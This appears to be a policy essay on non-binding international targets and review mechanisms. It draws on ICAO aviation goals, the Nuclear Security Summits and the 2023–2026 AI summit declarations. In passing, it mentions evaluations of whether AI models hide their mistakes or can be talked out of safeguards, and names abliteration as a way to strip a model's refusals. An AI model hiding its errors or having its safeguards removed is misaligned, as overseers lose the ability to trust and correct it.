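# Non-binding international targets and review mechanisms for AI safety and compute efficiency

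## What a non-binding target regime is

A non-binding target is a goal that an international body or group adopts without creating any legal duty to meet it. It usually comes with a way of measuring progress, plans from the participants, public reports, and a date for reviewing the results. The target and these arrangements together make up a regime. Governments and industries have run such regimes for aircraft fuel, gases that escape from chip factories, national greenhouse gas emissions, financial rules and epidemic readiness. Governments have been trying something similar for artificial intelligence since 2023, when Britain hosted the first of a series of international AI summits.

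No court can punish a participant for missing a non-binding target. Any influence the regime has must come from other sources, such as publicity or the expectations of other participants. Sceptics suspect that states mostly promise what they were going to do anyway.

### Treaties, standards and principles

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) classifies international arrangements by three properties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds its subjects. Precision means that the rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule and settle disputes about it. Each property is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

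| Form | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise treaty duty | High | High | Low | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) |
| Technical standard | Low | High | Low | Standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) |
| Statement of principles | Low | Low | Low | AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries |
| Non-binding target with review | Low | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | A shared efficiency goal with regular reports |

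Abbott and colleagues classify the Montreal Protocol and technical standards this way; the other classifications extend their scheme. The closest match in their scheme to a target with review is Agenda 21, the detailed and deliberately non-binding programme that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development. Fairly weak UN agencies oversaw it.

A technical standard specifies how to make or measure something, such as the electricity a data centre uses for each chatbot answer. A target could be to cut that electricity use by a fifth by 2030, which nobody could check without the standard. A statement of principles names values, such as "robustness, security and safety" in the OECD's list, and nobody can calculate whether a country has achieved them.

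A target can be demanding without being legally binding. Abbott and colleagues point out that an explicitly non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. Guzman (2003) treats legal form, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate "design elements", each of which increases what a state loses by breaking an agreement. States can therefore have monitoring without a treaty, which is roughly what a target regime is.

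Scholars call many of these arrangements "soft law" but disagree about what the term covers. For the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, an arrangement becomes softer as any of the three properties weakens, so a vague treaty is partly soft even though it binds. *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) limits the term to non-binding promises that create expectations about future conduct and non-binding interpretations of binding rules. This definition suits target regimes better, because a vague treaty and a precise voluntary target fail in different ways. Still, the line between binding and non-binding can blur. The United States never ratified SALT II, its 1979 arms control treaty with the Soviet Union. President Reagan disclaimed any legal obligation under it, then announced that the United States would observe the limits as long as the Soviet Union did, and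 both sides kept to them for several years.

### One turn of the cycle

In an invented example, six countries, including Norland, share a lake, and breweries in all six draw water from it. The governments have set up a Lake Commission with a small secretariat.

1. Target. The commission asks breweries around the lake to use 20% less water for each litre of beer by 2035 than they did in 2025. The year 2025 is the baseline, the point from which everyone counts progress. The commission assigns no share of the cut to any country, which makes this an aspirational goal: a non-binding target for a whole group.
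2. Metric. The commission settles on litres of water per litre of beer. This is an intensity metric, a quantity divided by output. The figure for 2025 is 5.0 in every country, so the target is 4.0.
3. Action plan. Norland makes a pledge, its own statement of what it will do towards the target: 4.2 by 2030. It also publishes an action plan, a list of measures with dates and expected effects. New bottle-washing machines should save 0.5 litres by 2027, and reuse of rinse water another 0.3 by 2029.
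4. Report. The breweries read their meters and send the figures to their government, which passes them to the commission for publication. In 2030 Norland reports 4.4.
5. Review. Officials from two other lake countries visit Norland with an independent engineer. This is peer review, the assessment of one participant by others under an agreed procedure. They find the bottle washers running and the rinse-water plant half built.
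6. Revision. Norland makes a new pledge. The commission decides whether to keep the target, tighten it or change the metric, and the cycle starts again.

Because the countries choose their own pledges and then submit to examination at set intervals, the arrangement is an example of pledge and review.

Norland missed its pledge by 0.2 litres but still improved by 0.6. The target may not have caused all of that improvement, because breweries replace worn-out bottle washers anyway, and newer machines use less water. Suppose the reviewers estimate that Norland would have reached 4.6 without the target. That figure is called business as usual. The gap between 4.6 and the 4.4 Norland reached is the additionality, the part of the improvement that the target caused. Here it is a third of the total. Nobody can observe the 4.6, though, and Norland has good reason to argue for a higher estimate.

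The choice of metric also matters, because water use per litre of beer can fall while total water use rises. If Norland's breweries made 100 million litres of beer in 2025 and 130 million in 2030, their water use per litre fell by 12%, from 5 litres to 4.4, but the total they drew from the lake rose from 500 million litres to 572 million.

All of this also assumes that the breweries are alike. A country that sold its beer only in large kegs would have washed few bottles and might have started at 3.5 with no effort. If another country's plants distilled whisky, a litre of their product would not have been comparable at all. Technical homogeneity is the extent to which participants make the same product with the same kinds of equipment, so that one metric measures the same thing for all of them.

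The commission could have avoided the measurement problem by adopting a process target, which calls for an activity instead of a measured result. It might have asked every brewery to publish a water plan by 2027. Anyone can check whether a plan exists, but a brewery can publish one and keep using as much water as before.

In a non-binding target regime, the international body convenes the participants, maintains the metric and publishes the reports. States make pledges, collect data and review one another. Companies own the equipment and usually the data, so most of the improvement depends on them. Outside assessors check whether the reported figures are true, if the companies give them access.

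A non-binding regime for AI depends more on companies, since a handful of them build the most capable systems and know most about them. Nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on Government.nl, alongside nine heads of state and government on 9 November 2026. The declaration assigns separate tasks to policy makers and developers and gives independent evaluators a role.

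### Why states choose a form that does not bind

States routinely negotiate a final agreement at length and then declare it unenforceable. Guzman and Meyer find this puzzling because large firms seldom do the same, though two firms may sign a non-binding letter of intent on the way to a contract.

States use non-binding instruments partly because they are quick to adopt. According to *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a briefing from K4DD, a British research programme on development and diplomacy, they are quicker to adopt than binding rules such as the European Union's AI Act, which take longer to negotiate and are slower to adapt. More states also join because non-binding instruments carry no built-in penalty for non-compliance, and companies and civil society groups can take part alongside them.

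Guzman and Meyer also argue that a binding rule deters more violations, but each violation that still happens does more damage to the group. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, and the injured state gains nothing from that loss. The other parties may also retaliate, which hurts both sides. If the parties expect a fair number of failures, especially honest ones, they may do better with a non-binding agreement.

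Uncertainty about the problem also pushes states toward soft law, because they may doubt that a rule written today will make sense in five years. Under what Guzman and Meyer call the delegation theory, soft law lets a state depart from an outdated rule with few consequences, in the hope that others will follow. If they do, the group has amended the rule without a formal renegotiation. But the same leniency also helps states that want to cheat. For AI the uncertainty is large. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), written by analysts who attended the New Delhi summit in February 2026, describes discussions of how models outgrow the tests designed for them. A treaty that fixed one test as the measure of safety could be out of date before enough parliaments had ratified it.

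Domestic politics can also lead a government to prefer a non-binding target. It may want to cooperate but know that its legislature would reject a treaty, or it may guard its freedom of action on principle. Abbott and colleagues observe that states turn to softer arrangements when they contest the norms, worry about sovereignty, or face a legal obligation that would be politically infeasible. They also cite Abbott and Snidal's argument that such arrangements may best accommodate parties with diverse interests.

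Hard law makes commitments more credible, as Ku and Diehl (2009) note in *International Law* when introducing Abbott and Snidal's essay, which does not claim that soft law is better. States choose between the two forms knowing that each has drawbacks. Soft law can also lead to binding law. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and a later covenant made many of its ideas binding. But Shaffer and Pollack, in *Hard v. Soft Law*, object that the literature has treated the two forms almost exclusively as alternatives or complements, when in practice they often work against each other. A voluntary AI target could help lead to a treaty, or it could give governments a reason never to write one.

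### The United States at New Delhi

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the meeting (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that bureaucracies and centralised control would hold back adoption, and that governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He also argued that a focus on speculative risks entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He warned governments against international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

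The United States then signed the New Delhi summit statement, though it had refused to sign the equivalent text in Paris a year earlier. According to Free Malaysia Today, the Indian government said it had delayed the statement by a day to gather as many signatures as possible, and 86 countries had signed when it came out. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 90 countries, including China and Russia, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund.

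Brookings cautiously reads the American signature as a possible sign that an administration opposed to binding rules and new international bodies is open to voluntary cooperation. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, took the signature as proof that the text required nothing of AI companies, and called the statement "another round of generic voluntary promises". The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it mattered that there were any commitments, and wanted countries to build on them with binding ones.

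The text supports Kak's reading. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no figure or deadline, so it is a statement of principles rather than a target. The signature therefore shows that Washington will accept a document that requires nothing of it, but not that it would accept a metric and a review. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, which is more specific and covers independent evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents, gives some reason to doubt that it would. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, but the US government did not. Only nine governments signed, a tenth of the New Delhi number. This fits the idea that states join more readily when joining commits them to less, though it may also reflect whom the hosts invited.

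### What the targets would measure in AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A model in this category may drop out of it the next year without having changed, so a target for frontier models applies to a changing set of products.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Evaluators might test whether a model can break into a computer network, whether it tends to hide its mistakes, or whether a determined user can talk it out of its safeguards. They run the model in a harness, which is the software, tools and settings that surround it during the test. A model with a web browser and many attempts may pass a test that the same model fails with one attempt and no tools, so a score means little without a description of the harness. Companies can already report publicly on their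 testing and other safety work through the HAIP framework, a voluntary scheme that the OECD runs for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct.

Compute efficiency is useful AI output per unit of computation, energy or hardware. Its inverse is an intensity metric, such as energy per token, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model processes at each step. Governments care about compute efficiency because AI uses a lot of electricity. The *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, a text from COP31, the UN climate conference in Turkey, is open to both states and companies. It reports that electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. Its signatories recognise the importance of measurement and reporting, but affirm that its objectives "create no new obligations".

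Two questions determine whether the lake commission's method can work for AI safety or compute efficiency. The first is whether such a regime makes participants act differently than they would have without it. The second is whether the answer depends on participants using similar technology. If it does, a method suited to near-identical breweries might fail for companies whose models, harnesses and chips all differ.

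## Setting the target

The lake commission in the earlier example set a target of cutting water use per litre of beer by 20% from its 2025 level by 2035. Real negotiators can spend years on a target this short, because each part of it affects who has to change and by how much. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has adopted four non-binding climate goals for international flights, and the differences between them illustrate most of the choices involved in setting a target.

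### What to count

The brewery target used an intensity metric. An absolute target instead sets a total, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A rate target sets a speed of improvement, usually a percentage per year, and can apply to a total or to an intensity. The four goals below come from *Resolution A42-21*, which ICAO's assembly of member states passed in 2025.

| Goal | Type | Metric | Baseline | Date |
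|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% better fuel efficiency a year | Rate, applied to an intensity | Volume of fuel per revenue tonne-kilometre | The year before | Every year to 2050 |
| No growth in net emissions | Absolute | Net carbon emissions | 2020 | From 2020 onwards |
| 5% lower emissions through cleaner fuels | Relative to business as usual | CO2 emissions | The same year without any cleaner fuels | 2030 |
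| Net-zero emissions | Absolute | Net carbon emissions | None needed | 2050 |

A revenue tonne-kilometre is one tonne of paying load, passengers or cargo, carried for one kilometre. Airlines can therefore improve the figure by buying better aircraft, flying straighter routes, or filling more seats.

States that expect their airlines to grow have an obvious reason to prefer an intensity metric, and the assembly openly says it wants policies that reduce engine emissions "without negatively impacting the growth of air transport", especially in developing economies. A less self-interested reason is that airlines control their fuel efficiency far better than they control demand. *Environmental Trends in Aviation to 2070*, a chapter by Fleming, Rhodes and colleagues in ICAO's 2025 Environmental Report, found that uncertainty about future demand is roughly twice as large as the whole range of savings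 expected from technology and operations. Whether the industry met a fixed target for total emissions would therefore depend mostly on traffic. An intensity target removes that dependence but doesn't limit total emissions.

If a rate target compares each year's figure only with the one before, recovering from a bad year counts as progress. Suppose airlines use 100 units of fuel per tonne-kilometre, then 125 in a year when their aircraft fly half empty, then 100 again. The last change counts as a 20% improvement, ten times the 2% annual goal, though the airlines are back where they started. ICAO partly addressed this for the years up to 2020 by setting the target as an annual average over the whole period, so that losses in a bad year counted against gains in other years.

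ICAO also sets a process target by asking each state to submit an action plan. Such targets are attractive when nobody agrees on a metric, as is usually the case in AI safety.

### Counting from when, and until when

In 2010, the year 2020 must have looked like a sensible baseline for holding aviation emissions steady, because it was a round number and left ten years to prepare. But the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Fleming and colleagues report that passenger traffic, measured in kilometres flown by paying passengers, fell 67% in 2020. Nobody could hold a recovering industry to that year's emissions. ICAO switched to a baseline derived from 2019 for its offsetting scheme, which has its own rules, but the general goal in the 2025 resolution still refers to 2020.

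A baseline can also be hypothetical. The 5% goal for 2030 compares actual emissions with what they would have been if airlines had used no cleaner fuels. If that figure were 700 million tonnes of CO2, airlines would meet the goal at 665 million tonnes, well above the 593 million that Fleming and colleagues give for international aviation in 2018. This baseline isolates the contribution of the fuels, whereas a comparison with 2018 would also reflect traffic growth. Estimating the baseline is fairly easy for aviation fuels because engineers know how much conventional fuel each tonne of the alternative replaces, but an AI target defined against business as usual would have to rest on guesswork.

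Net zero needs no baseline, because zero is the same whatever the starting level, but its date is a problem. The assembly adopted the 2050 goal in 2022, and few of the officials in the room could expect to answer for the result 28 years later. A nearer date, like the 2030 one for fuels, lets reviewers check the result while the people who made the promise are still around. But it also leaves less time to replace equipment such as aircraft, which stay in service for decades.

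### Who has to meet it

All four goals are aspirational. Under the resolution, the fuel-efficiency goal "would not attribute specific obligations to individual States", and each state's circumstances and capabilities will determine how it may voluntarily contribute. Similar wording accompanies the other goals.

Some of this caution has historical causes. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first treaty with emission limits for rich countries, those countries were to pursue cuts in international aviation emissions through ICAO. ICAO's members then had to reconcile two principles, both of which the resolution acknowledges. The first, from climate diplomacy, is "common but differentiated responsibilities", which means that rich countries should do more. The second, from ICAO's founding treaty, the Chicago Convention, is non-discrimination and equal opportunity to develop international aviation.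 Airlines from rich and poor countries may compete for the same passengers on the same route, so a stricter duty for one is hard to reconcile with non-discrimination, but identical duties are hard to reconcile with differentiated responsibilities. Members can postpone this dispute by setting a collective goal without dividing it among countries.

The wording also weakens from goal to goal. States and relevant organisations "will work through ICAO to achieve" the fuel efficiency improvement. They will work together to "strive to achieve" the goal of holding emissions at the 2020 level. They "are encouraged to work together to strive to achieve" net zero, with each state contributing "within its own national timeframe". A state planning to reach net zero well after 2050 would therefore still be acting consistently with the resolution, even though the group could then miss its 2050 date.

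Individual targets would make it clear which members had failed. They would also require the members to agree on a formula for dividing up the effort, by traffic, wealth or past emissions, and each formula would leave some members worse off, who could refuse to sign. Pledge and review needs no formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the pledges add up to the collective goal.

### Choosing the level

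Negotiators can choose a number because they have calculated that it is achievable, or because it sounds ambitious without alarming anyone. ICAO's members commissioned a large feasibility study before adopting the net-zero goal in 2022. The study examined how far the sector could cut its own CO2 worldwide under several technical scenarios, and the resolution describes it as the basis for the assembly's decision. For the older 2% goal, the resolution records only that the assembly adopted it in 2010 and reaffirmed it, unchanged, in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022.

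The aviation industry had meanwhile chosen a lower target. Its trade bodies, which represent airlines, airports, air traffic services, business aviation and manufacturers, announced a collective commitment to improve CO2 efficiency by an average of 1.5% a year from 2009 to 2020, three-quarters of the rate governments were asking for.

A feasibility study can show negotiators which measures matter most. ICAO's study found that cleaner fuels would reduce emissions more by 2050 than new aircraft or better flight operations, and that producing these fuels would require up to $3.2 trillion of investment by then. Such a study makes negotiations more useful because states have to object to a goal's cost, or to their share of it, rather than claim that the goal is impossible.

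But a study can show that fuel plants are technically feasible without showing that anyone will build them. Fleming and colleagues, for example, use a fuel scenario that starts from the amount needed for ICAO's 2030 goal and relies on assumptions about raw materials and technology for later years. They warn that current production announcements do not support the scenario. Even with those fuels, they project that the CO2 remaining after other improvements would fall by only 53% in 2050, leaving nearly half of it in the target year for net zero.

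### What 2% a year adds up to

Small annual reductions compound. If fuel per tonne-kilometre falls by 2% a year, after 40 years it is 0.98^40, or 0.446, of its starting level, a fall of about 55%. The fall is less than 80% (40 times 2%) because each year's cut applies to a smaller amount.

Total fuel use also depends on traffic. If traffic grows by a share *g* each year and fuel per tonne-kilometre falls by a share *r*, total fuel use changes each year by a factor of (1 + *g*) × (1 − *r*). If traffic grows by 4.1% a year and the 2% goal is met, the factor is 1.041 × 0.98, or about 1.020, so fuel use still rises by about 2% a year. The table shows the results for the goal and for two slower rates.

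| Fall in fuel per tonne-kilometre, each year | Fall after 40 years | Change in total fuel use, each year | Total fuel use after 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 55% | +2.0% | 2.2 times the start |
| 1.5% | 45% | +2.5% | 2.7 times the start |
| 1.1% | 36% | +3.0% | 3.2 times the start |

With traffic growing at 4.1% a year, airlines could meet the goal every year for four decades and still burn more than twice as much fuel at the end. To keep total fuel use flat, they would have to improve efficiency by about 3.9% a year. Fleming and colleagues expect slower traffic growth, averaging 3.2% a year from 2018 to 2070. At that pace, fuel use would still rise by about 1.1% a year if airlines met the goal, and keeping it flat would require a 3.1% annual improvement.

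The 2% goal is still useful, because the difference between the first and last rows of the table is a great deal of fuel. But a government that cares about total emissions needs an absolute target as well as an intensity target. ICAO eventually adopted two absolute targets.

The same calculation applies to AI computing. If a company halves the energy it uses per token while its customers request three times as many tokens, its electricity use goes up by half.

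### How far aviation has got

Some aviation efficiency figures describe new aircraft as they leave the factory, while others describe the whole fleet in service, including older aircraft, on its actual routes and with its actual loads. People easily confuse the two. ICAO's 2% goal applies to the whole fleet.

The fuel efficiency of new aircraft and the average for a whole fleet can improve at very different rates. A hypothetical airline owns 20 identical aircraft, each of which burns 100 units of fuel per tonne-kilometre. A manufacturer releases a model that burns 80, and the airline replaces one old aircraft a year. The figure for new aircraft drops by 20% immediately and then stays the same, while the fleet average falls to 99 in the first year and takes 20 years to reach 80. Either figure may therefore improve more than the other in a given year. Airlines can also improve the fleet average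 without buying aircraft, by filling seats or shortening routes.

According to the resolution, aircraft produced today are "about 80 per cent more fuel efficient per passenger kilometre than in the 1960s". This could mean two things. If a passenger-kilometre takes 80% less fuel, the improvement over roughly 60 years averages about 2.6% a year, which is above the assembly's 2% goal. If a litre of fuel carries a passenger 80% further, the average is about 1% a year, or half the goal. This ambiguity is a good reason to specify the unit in a target, as the assembly did for its 2% goal.

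Fleming and colleagues, most of whom work for US, British and Swiss aviation and transport authorities, modelled international aviation under four fuel scenarios. The first assumes that aircraft technology stays at what manufacturers were producing in 2018 and that operations do not improve. The second assumes that the fuel efficiency of new aircraft entering the fleet after 2018 improves by 0.96% a year, with small operational gains. The third and fourth use more optimistic expert assessments of what manufacturers could achieve and assume larger operational gains.

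In an optimistic scenario, the chapter finds that fleet-wide fuel efficiency, measured by volume of fuel per revenue tonne-kilometre, improves by an average of 1.5% a year from 2015 to 2050, or 1.6% a year from 2015 to 2070. The chapter attributes this rate to its third scenario in one passage and its fourth in another, but both are optimistic. It concludes that the 2% goal "is unlikely to be met by 2050". If the industry improved by 1.5% a year from 2021 to 2050 instead of 2%, each tonne-kilometre in 2050 would take about a sixth more fuel than the goal implies.

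This is a projection and not a record of what airlines achieved, so it cannot prove that the goal has failed. Still, it comes from ICAO's own technical committee, whose members had no incentive to embarrass the organisation. With technology frozen, they expect fuel use in 2070 to be 4.1 times that of 2018. The third scenario is 46% lower, which still works out at about 2.2 times. (The chapter's closing summary gives a range of 3 to 4.1 times, which seems to leave out the better scenarios.)

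Fuel is a large cost for airlines, so they would have bought more efficient aircraft even without the goal. The projected 1.5% improvement matches what the industry itself promised for the years to 2020. The periods differ and the match may be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that the 2% goal led airlines to do more than they already intended. The goal has been more clearly useful as a benchmark, since it lets anyone see that expected fuel use is above the target level and roughly by how much. No state has to explain the gap, because the goal was never divided into national shares.

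### What the AI declarations commit anyone to

ICAO's goals have a metric, a date and, where they need one, a baseline, but no individual party is responsible for meeting them. The main AI declarations can be checked for the same four elements.

| Text | Metric | Baseline | Date | Responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | None | None | None, apart from a further summit in 2024 | Countries and developers, in general terms |
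| New Delhi summit statement, February 2026 | None | None | None | None; participation is voluntary |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | None | None | None | Policy makers, researchers and developers, with separate tasks for some |
| ICAO's 2% goal, for comparison | Fuel per revenue tonne-kilometre | The year before | Every year to 2050 | States and relevant organisations, collectively |

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the Bletchley Declaration at the 2023 summit in Britain. They agreed to identify shared risks, build scientific understanding of them, and develop their own national policies. They also affirmed that developers of the most powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They left evaluation metrics for later, which was reasonable because few governments then had anyone who could test a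 frontier model. The only part of the declaration that can be checked as a target is whether the countries met again, which they did.

The New Delhi statement also sets no figures or deadlines for energy. India organised the summit around seven themes, or "chakras", one of which covered resilience, innovation and efficiency. A signatory can endorse efficient AI without knowing whether success would mean less energy per token, less energy in total, or cheaper chips. The aviation example suggests that the choice of measure matters a lot.

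The Paris Declaration describes itself as building on earlier efforts, including the company commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of September 2026. In the text published by Government.nl, the strength of each promise depends heavily on its verb.

When the signatories "commit" or "agree" to something, it is usually a process target. Policy makers, researchers and developers commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, and to create a public repository for them. Policy makers commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to implementing mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. An outsider could in principle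 check whether each of these exists.

Other passages use softer verbs, and a company could fulfil them just by holding the opinion they state. Policy makers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that settle who is accountable for large-scale damage. Developers "acknowledge the risk" that users will remove a model's safeguards, for instance through abliteration, a way of editing a model so that it stops refusing requests. The signatories also recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

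Macron put independent evaluation first among the meeting's priorities, but the developers' promise on it is qualified twice. They commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Because the second qualification ties the promise to existing practice, a company that already lets a few outsiders test its models before release can point to that arrangement and change nothing. A company that allows no outside testing might have to start, though it could also argue that testing was not appropriate.

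The public repository would be easier to turn into a proper target. A hypothetical version might be that signatory developers will publish independent evaluation findings for 90% of the frontier models they release in 2028, up from the share they managed in 2026. This target has a metric, a baseline, a date and a responsible party, and a reviewer could count the models with published findings. It would not measure the quality of the evaluations, and the companies would still decide which findings were sensitive.

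A target can also have a deadline without a calendar date. The day before a separate charter on children and AI was adopted, Macron said that companies would accept the principle of audit and certification before they put models in children's hands, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). A deadline of "before release" applies to every new model, so it suits an industry that replaces its products every few months better than a 2030 target would. The Paris Declaration sets no such deadline for independent evaluation.

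### The argument over Paris

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies as signatories of the Paris Declaration. The Dutch government's page, the latest official list, has nine of each, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to her list and omitting Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatories. It is the same document as the "Paris Call" in many news reports, because the French presidency published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

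Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, objects that the text lacks enforcement power. Her article also notes that it sets no shared risk limits. A shared limit would be a kind of absolute target, a level of danger that no signatory's model may exceed. The declaration instead refers to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so the level can differ from country to country. At least one signatory, Japan, favours this flexibility. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same report notes that the French presidency's communiqué contained no timetable or sanctions.

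Before the Paris meeting, CeSIA had set out its wider case in *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraints for AI"), which argues for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that draws up nuclear safety standards and carries out inspections. The new agency could set common red lines and verify that developers respected them. CeSIA thinks voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, circumvented or ignored. It concedes that data centres differ from nuclear plants in obvious ways, but believes some methods of control would carry over.

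The French presidency argues that the declaration gathers commitments from AI companies, for the first time, behind a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). That claim needs some qualification, because companies had made safety commitments at Seoul two years earlier. It is newer for heads of government and chief executives to sign one text that gives each group its own tasks. In the declaration, the signatories also argue that no state, company or international organisation can manage all these risks alone, and that a predictable framework helps companies too. Macron has gone further and described France's efforts, including the charter on children, as the beginning of regulation for frontier AI.

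CeSIA is right about the current text. Its target has no number or date, so nobody can miss it. But before governments can enforce a red line, such as a limit on how well a model may carry out a cyberattack, they need a test whose results they all accept. The common evaluation framework promised in Paris might produce one. ICAO's members could agree on fuel per tonne-kilometre in 2010 because airlines already measured fuel and load in the same units.

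That defence would be stronger if the signatories had said when the framework should be ready. They wrote of "the urgency of achieving tangible and immediate results" but set no deadline. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to give AI a prominent place when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, and the signatories could use that meeting to set a date for the framework and the repository.

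## Turning a target into action plans and pledges

ICAO's members have never divided their climate goals into national shares. Each state writes its own action plan and decides what to put in it, so the quality of the plans depends on the people writing them.

A usable plan has six parts: a baseline, a list of measures, the expected effect of each, the resources to carry it out, a date, and a person responsible. In the earlier brewery example, Norland's plan listed measures with dates and expected savings but gave no budget and named no official. When reviewers found the rinse-water plant half built a year after it was due, they could not tell from the plan whether the money had run out or who was responsible for finding more.

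### ICAO's State Action Plans

A state starts by nominating a focal point, usually an official in its civil aviation authority or transport ministry, as ICAO explains in *State Action Plans Frequently Asked Questions*. The official assembles a team from airlines, airports, fuel producers and other ministries, and writes a plan with at least five elements:

1. Contact details for the focal point.
2. A baseline scenario, which forecasts the state's international traffic, fuel use and CO2 emissions up to 2050 if it takes no action.
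3. The measures the state has chosen.
4. The expected results, meaning the estimated effect of those measures on the baseline.
5. Any help the state needs, such as finance, technology or training.

This baseline is a business-as-usual forecast, so a plan can show a large saving while emissions rise. Suppose a state's international flights emit 700,000 tonnes of CO2 today and would emit 1 million tonnes in 2035 without action. New aircraft should cut the 2035 figure by 10%, and more direct routes should cut the remainder by 5%, which gives 855,000 tonnes. The state can claim a saving of 145,000 tonnes even though its emissions have grown by 155,000. The state also writes the forecast itself. If it had predicted 1.1 million tonnes, the same two measures would have appeared to save about 160,000.

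The template covers only part of what a usable plan needs. Its only budget item is the help a state wants from others, and the focal point is responsible for the document rather than for the measures in it.

ICAO helps states prepare their plans with a step-by-step manual, software that estimates the benefits of common measures, seminars, a free online course and comments on drafts. Under a "buddy" programme, states that have submitted a plan help others write theirs. The same tools can work for nearly every state because airlines around the world fly similar aircraft on similar fuel. After a state submits its plan, ICAO staff send comments on an informal feedback form, which the state may ignore. They also ask the state to update its plan at least every three years.

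States' action plans now cover almost all international air traffic. ICAO (2019) reported plans from 117 states, which accounted for 93.7% of that traffic, measured in revenue tonne-kilometres. By 31 October 2025, 154 states had submitted plans, and they accounted for 99.3% (ICAO, 2025). The other 39 of ICAO's 193 members together handled less than 1%.

The content of the plans is less impressive. In its original guidance, ICAO (2011) did not require a particular level of detail and accepted anything from simple compilations of data to elaborate reports. Mithal and Rutherford (2023) reviewed 17 plans in *Towards Net-Zero Aviation State Action Plans*, a report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They checked whether each target or measure was specific, measurable and tied to a date. Sixteen plans had measures to improve efficiency, but only six had an interim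 emissions target and only four had a clear one for 2050. Rich countries' plans were generally clearer. Outsiders could not have checked every plan this way, because only 97 of the 143 submitted by then were public and available in English.

Even a clear plan may not help much with the collective goal. Mithal and Rutherford rated Australia's plan the clearest, but its 2030 and 2050 targets cover domestic emissions, while ICAO's goals cover international flights. Indonesia set a precise target of 5% alternative fuel by 2025, to be made from palm oil, which can cause higher life-cycle emissions than ordinary jet fuel. India listed Air India's purchase of newer Boeing aircraft, which the airline might well have bought anyway. Rwanda expected to save about 46% of its CO2 by 2030 compared with business as usual, but its emissions could still rise.

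There is little sign that near-universal submission of action plans has brought results. ICAO's own modellers still expect fuel efficiency to miss the 2% annual goal. The plans may have reduced the shortfall, but nobody can test this by comparing states with and without plans, because states with plans now account for almost all the traffic. The administrative benefit is more certain, since a government that has written a plan has at least counted its emissions and brought its airlines and ministries together.

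### Gifts to the Nuclear Security Summits

President Obama started the Nuclear Security Summits to keep the ingredients of nuclear weapons away from terrorists. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016, and 53 countries took part. At the first meeting, the leaders jointly vowed to secure all nuclear material within four years. No binding international rules or inspections existed to check how well a state guarded its material, because governments regarded guarding it as a purely national responsibility.

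The organisers therefore expected each government to bring a "house gift", a pledge to take a specific action at home or with others. *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018) counted more than 935 of these pledges over the four summits, an average of 18 per state. Smaller groups of governments also offered "gift baskets", joint pledges that went further than the full summit could agree to. Participants presented 13 gift baskets in 2012, and 42 of the 53 countries signed at least one, according to the Arms Control Association (2014). In a 2014 gift basket, 36 countries promised to write the International Atomic Energy Agency's voluntary security guidelines into their national regulations. China and India joined that pledge in 2016.

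Countries kept most of their pledges. In 2010, 29 countries made over 50 pledges, and they had completed roughly 60% of them about a year later, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Davenport (2012) reported in *Assessing the Nuclear Security Summit* that the figure had reached about 80% by the Seoul summit. Chile gave up its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, and Ukraine did the same before Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The Irish Times, in *Nuclear security system still little more than theory*, attributed Ukraine's shipments to its 2010 pledge and argued that the stakes in Crimea would otherwise have been considerably higher.

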